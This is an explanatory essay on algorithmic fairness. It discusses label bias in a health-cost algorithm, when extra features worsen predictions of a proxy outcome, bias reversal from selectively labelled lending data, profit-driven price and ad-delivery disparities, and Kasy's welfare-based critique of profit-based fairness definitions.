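Renewal discounts at one British insurer suggest that such gaps persist in actual prices. Insurethebox, which sells telematics policies, does not use sex to set premiums. After their first year, women still received larger renewal discounts than men in almost every age group, according to Insurance Times. Only men aged 26 to 30 got discounts close to women's. The company attributed this mainly to speeding, which it said was 130% more common among 17-year-old men than among women of the same age.

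## Is accurate, profitable prediction the same as fair treatment?

Lenders and car insurers can eventually check their predictions against whether a borrower defaults or a driver makes a claim. Many other organisations can't observe the outcome they care about, so they train a model on something easier to record. An employer might use supervisors' ratings in place of productivity. If the errors in the recorded measure differ by group (label bias), a model can predict that measure very accurately and still treat one group badly.

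### When cost stands in for need

The best-known example comes from American health care. Many health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one that used a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, but not race, to predict how much the patient would cost in the next. At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically picked out patients with scores in the top 3%.

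The study compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients. The algorithm was well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8.

Black patients in the study cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone had insurance, but poorer patients may struggle to get to a clinic or take time off work, and some Black patients distrust the health system. A model that predicted cost accurately therefore had to underestimate Black patients' needs. Checking calibration within groups would not have revealed the problem, because that check normally uses the label the model was trained on, which here was cost.

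Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way but with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
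| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label without adding any features nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding in its own data on 3.7 million patients. When it worked with the researchers on a label that combined cost and health, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score fell by 84%.

Profit-seeking might or might not lead a firm to make such a change. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) offers two interpretations of the case. Cost may have been a convenient but poor measure of what the hospitals wanted to know. Or it may have been the right target for hospitals and insurers that want to maximise profit, but the wrong one for society. A firm with a poor measure of its own profit loses money and has a reason to find a better one.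 A firm that measures its profit correctly has no such reason, and extra features would only help it predict the same target more accurately.

### When an extra feature does harm

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when adding a feature makes predictions of the true outcome worse. Suppose a model uses features X to predict a label Y′, a proxy for the true outcome Y, and the firm is considering adding a feature Z as a linear term. Leaving Z out gives a smaller squared error on Y if, among people with the same X, Z is associated with Y′ but is either not associated with Y or associated with it in the opposite direction.

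Their example is a model that predicts arrests as a stand-in for crime. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one who lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there is more likely to lead to an arrest. That person is therefore likely to commit fewer offences in future, but may still be arrested more often. Adding neighbourhood to the model raises this person's score when it should lower it.

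This example uses the equations in the paper's 2023 preprint. All variables have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Policing and behaviour each raise arrests by 0.4 per unit, the correlation between past and future behaviour is 0.4, and neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour.

| Features | Squared error on arrests | Squared error on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (predict the average for everyone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
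| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

A developer who could see only the middle column would add neighbourhood as a feature. The resulting model predicts behaviour worse than a model with no features.

The theorem also implies a rule for how strong a feature's real effect must be. Let c be the change in the predicted label when Z rises by one unit and X stays fixed, and let b be the corresponding change in the true outcome. Adding Z changes the squared error on the true outcome by

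v × c × (c − 2b),

where v is the variance that remains in Z once X is known. If c is positive, Z helps only when b is more than half of c. In the example, c is 0.37 and b is −0.08. A feature can therefore point in the right direction and still do harm, if the label exaggerates its importance more than twofold.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove, however, that more information still helps if the label differs from the truth only by random error unrelated to the features. But a developer who cannot observe the true outcome cannot calculate b. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues analysed 25,918 real felony cases, they had to simulate who would reoffend, and whether including neighbourhood helped depended on what they assumed about crime in heavily policed areas.

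The health data provide a more direct test because they record both cost and illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 features and a smaller one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, using the smaller model enrolled more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. This is strong evidence against always adding features, although the data were a synthetic version of the hospital's records. The larger model also included race, so the comparison does not show how much harm past costs did by themselves.

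### Biased inputs and biased labels

Stucchio (2016) argued in a blog post that critics of algorithms overlook how a model can correct a bias in its data. His argument is sound for errors in the features, which are what his simulations cover.

In one simulation, a quarter of students are Black, and ability has the same distribution in both groups. Two admissions tests measure ability with some noise, and each lowers Black students' scores by 0.5. College grades depend only on ability and luck. A linear model with race as an input gives each test a weight of about a third. It also adds about a third of a point to Black students' predicted grades, which cancels the effect of the two deductions on the prediction.

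With the same figures, a model without race would predict grades about 0.31 lower for Black students, though the two groups would do equally well. Adding tests with the same flaw would widen this gap, to about 0.61 with nine tests, because the model puts more weight on the scores and therefore on the deductions in them. Phelps's argument that better information makes group membership irrelevant does not apply to features that share a bias.

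Stucchio also removed race and added three features that were much more common among Black students. The model gave each a positive weight, so these proxies partly undid the tests' bias. When the tests were fair, the weights stayed close to zero, even with 28 such features. The two-factor formula predicts these results, and they show that a proxy effect can favour the group that the other features underrate.

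The correction works only because the college grades are accurate. The table shows what a model that uses race would learn if professors also marked Black students down by a third of a point.

| What is biased | Model's adjustment for Black students | Error in their average predicted performance |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | +1/3 | 0 |
| Grades only | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Tests and grades | 0 | −1/3 |

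The error in the last row is the hardest to detect. The model underrates Black students by a third of a point, but its predictions match the recorded grades in both groups. Race also adds nothing to the prediction of grades, so the tests seem to screen it off.

Rambachan and colleagues split the difference between two groups' average predictions into three parts: the difference in their true outcomes, the difference in how far the label mismeasures those outcomes, and the difference in the model's errors in predicting the label. Extra features can reduce the third part, but they don't correct a mismeasured label or change the groups' true outcomes.

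An auditor can look for label bias by comparing several candidate labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tests a method for doing this on a sample of 1,024 patients from the health-cost data. The approach works only if someone has recorded a better label than the biased one.

### Seeing only the loans that were made

A lender's records can also be misleading when every label is correct, because they show repayment only for people the lender accepted. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses data from LendingClub, an online lender that made 53,367 loans in 2012 and rejected 337,277 applications. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants, 86% of the total, would have repaid.

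*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on a prejudiced lender's decisions can favour the group the lender was prejudiced against. Suppose that applicants from groups A and B have identical files. In each group, a third of applicants have a 90% chance of repaying, a third 80% and a third 40%, for an average of 70%. A loan officer can tell the three kinds of applicant apart in an interview but doesn't record the impression. The officer lends to members of A whose chance of repaying is above 75%, the threshold for profit, but out of prejudice requires 85% from members of B. Whether a model trained on the officer's records inherits or reverses this prejudice depends on what the lender trains it to predict.

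| What the model predicts | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment among people who received loans | 85% | 90% |
| Whether the officer approved the loan | 67% | 33% |
| Repayment, counting every refusal as a default | 57% | 30% |

The first model favours B because the officer accepted only B's best applicants. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and prove that the more prejudiced the decision-maker was against a group, the more such a model favours that group. The other two models inherit the prejudice. The first model is also inaccurate. It would approve everybody with this file, and if the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 3 from a default, it would lose an average of 0.2 per loan.

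They tested the theory with records of police searches in New York from 2008 to 2013, deleting some searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias. As the simulated officers became more biased against Black people, a model trained on whether searches found contraband placed fewer Black people in the riskier half, while a model trained on whom the officers searched placed more there.

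Bias reversal requires correct labels, a decision-maker who applies a stricter standard to one group, and information that the decision-maker used but did not record. If the model cannot use group membership, bias reversal also depends on how well the other features reveal membership. The result is the same as using membership directly if they reveal it perfectly, but the gap between groups can move either way if they reveal it only partly. Rambachan and colleagues rightly use the result to argue that biased data need not produce a biased model, but this does not show that the model will be fair. For example, a lender that had favoured a group in the past could end up with a model that is too harsh on that group.

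A firm that maximises profit won't necessarily choose the model that reverses the bias. According to *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (2022), once the past decision-maker's prejudice passes a certain level, a firm earns more by copying that decision-maker's decisions than by training on the outcomes of accepted applicants.

Missing outcomes also make some measures of fairness hard to calculate. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that a lender can compare groups' approval rates without knowing who would have repaid, but cannot compare how often it wrongly refuses people in each group. Measuring error rates only among accepted people is a poor substitute, and *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that a guarantee of fairness among accepted people may not hold for all applicants.

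Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes instead. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (2024) uses a simple model to label the rejected applicants whose outcomes it predicts most confidently, then adds them to the training data. The simple model is trained on accepted applicants, so it cannot show that a whole type of rejected applicant would have repaid. Lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants would reveal this, but it would also lead to more defaults. Stucchio recommends a similar experiment for colleges that have admitted few Black students.

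### Profit that does not come from predicting risk

Even with correct and complete records, a firm may use its model to predict something other than risk. Suppose a lender can earn 40 from each loan at a low interest rate or 100 at a high one. Everyone is equally likely to repay, but people who compare lenders will go elsewhere if offered the high rate. Groups A and B are the same size, but 70% of people in A compare lenders and only 40% in B do.

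| What the lender knows | Offered the high rate in A | Offered the high rate in B | Profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 45 |
| Group membership | 0% | 100% | 50 |
| Who compares lenders | 30% | 60% | 67 |

As in the savings example, the best feature makes group membership useless to the lender and yields the most profit. But here the remaining 30-point gap is unrelated to risk. Members of B pay more because more of them accept the first offer, perhaps because they have fewer banks nearby. Since the feature is unrelated to creditworthiness, a lender would struggle to defend using it where disparate-impact law applies.

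But removing the feature would not help B, because the lender would then offer everyone the high rate. People in both groups who compare lenders would lose a cheap loan. Uniform prices can also do harm in shops. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that poorer households pay more when retailers set prices nationally.

In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an online advertisement for careers in science and technology that the advertiser intended to reach men and women equally. Fewer women than men saw it, although women who saw it were more likely to click. Other advertisers were willing to pay more to reach young women, so a system designed to get the most views for the money showed the advertisement to more men. Better information about who wanted such a career would not have removed this incentive, because it came from the higher price of showing advertisements to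 women.

Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through Optimization*, bought job and housing advertisements on Facebook with neutral targeting settings. The audiences still differed by race and sex. The advertiser's budget and the advertisement's content both contributed, partly because Facebook predicted which users would find each advertisement relevant.

These findings apply to the systems in use at the time. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, settled a housing-discrimination case with the US Justice Department. Meta agreed to build a system that makes the people who see a housing advertisement more similar, in sex and estimated race, to the people eligible to see it. It planned to use the same method for job and credit advertisements. The settlement was due to run until June 2026. The remedy gave the system more information about groups, because Meta cannot correct a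 racial imbalance without estimating it.

### If prediction were perfect

Suppose a lender has correct labels, earns money only from repayment, and knows exactly who will repay. In the savings example, it would approve 900 people in A and 700 in B. Its profit would rise from 1,120 to 1,600, and the gap in wrongful refusals would fall from 27 points to zero. The outcome gap would fall from 40 points to 20, and more features would not reduce it further.

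Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, proves a general version. Let w be the profit threshold and R the profit per applicant that the lender loses compared with perfect foresight, in units where the gain from a repaid loan and the loss from a default add up to 1. The gap between the groups' rates of wrongful refusal is then at most

R / min(w, 1 − w) × [1 / P(A, Y = 1) + 1 / P(B, Y = 1)],

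where P(A, Y = 1) is the share of all applicants who belong to A and would repay. A similar limit applies to wrongful approvals. As R approaches zero, both gaps must disappear.

Kasy concludes that the well-known conflicts between definitions of fairness, and between fairness and profit, vanish when profits are maximised, but this is true only of a firm with perfect foresight. The lender with savings data already earns as much as its information allows, yet its gap is 27 points. Kasy's limit on that gap is above 100 points, so it excludes no possible gap. The lender would need to earn about 1,561 of the possible 1,600 before the formula guaranteed a gap below 10 points. Real credit models are far less accurate than that. The lending platform's inputs, for example, identified the riskier borrower in only about two-thirds of pairs.

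### Whose interests does a definition of fairness serve?

Kasy's main objection does not depend on how accurate models are. It develops Kasy and Abebe's 2021 argument that common definitions of fairness treat bias as a departure from profit maximisation, and so build in the firm's interests. For example, under Becker's test, a lender discriminates if it could earn more by treating a group better. Definitions based on error rates also allow unequal treatment when people differ in what they contribute to the firm's goal.

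Kasy imagines a company that promotes the employees it predicts will add most to profits. The company passes over a Black woman because its model predicts that she will have children, and a Black man because it predicts that he will care for elderly relatives. An economist testifies that the model isn't biased, since it maximises profit as intended. Many people would think the economist has missed what is wrong.

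Kasy proposes instead asking how decisions affect people's welfare, with more weight on people who are worse off. One way is to choose the rule with the highest average of v(Y), where Y is a person's welfare and v rises more slowly as Y grows. If Y is income and v is its logarithm, an extra $1,000 counts almost four times as much for someone on $10,000 as for someone on $40,000. Equal approval rates would not satisfy this standard either, because they don't reflect inequality within each group or that a loan may matter more to some people than to others.

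The objection fits calibration well. It does not fit the outcome gap, as Kasy says, or a rule against relying on group membership, since following that rule can cost a lender money. Kasy criticises profit-based definitions for permitting statistical discrimination, but that criticism does not apply to the rule.

There is also a good case for the definitions that Kasy criticises. A lender that refuses profitable borrowers from one group harms them and gains nothing, so people who disagree about how much inequality is acceptable can still agree that this is wrong. An auditor can find such cases in the lender's records, as happened in the comparison of returns on 79,000 loans. Error rates also distinguish between two complaints. Applicants who are refused but would have repaid lose a loan that would have benefited both sides, while borrowers who default can be left worse off by the loan.

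Measuring welfare is harder. Kasy suggests estimating how a decision affects people with similar features, which works if some of them got the loan and others did not. A lender with a strict cut-off approves everyone above it and nobody below, so its records don't show what a loan would have done for the people it refused.

The two approaches are partly compatible. Kasy accepts that bias in the narrow sense can be one cause of unequal welfare, and allows for a standard that also gives some weight to profit. Rambachan and colleagues argue that a decision-maker who wants more equal outcomes should still start from the most accurate prediction and then change who gets accepted, because removing features would discard information about whom to help. In a related model, they find that a regulator with this aim should let firms use any feature that predicts the true outcome. This result depends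 on firms having to disclose their training data and methods, and on their predicting an outcome that the regulator also cares about.
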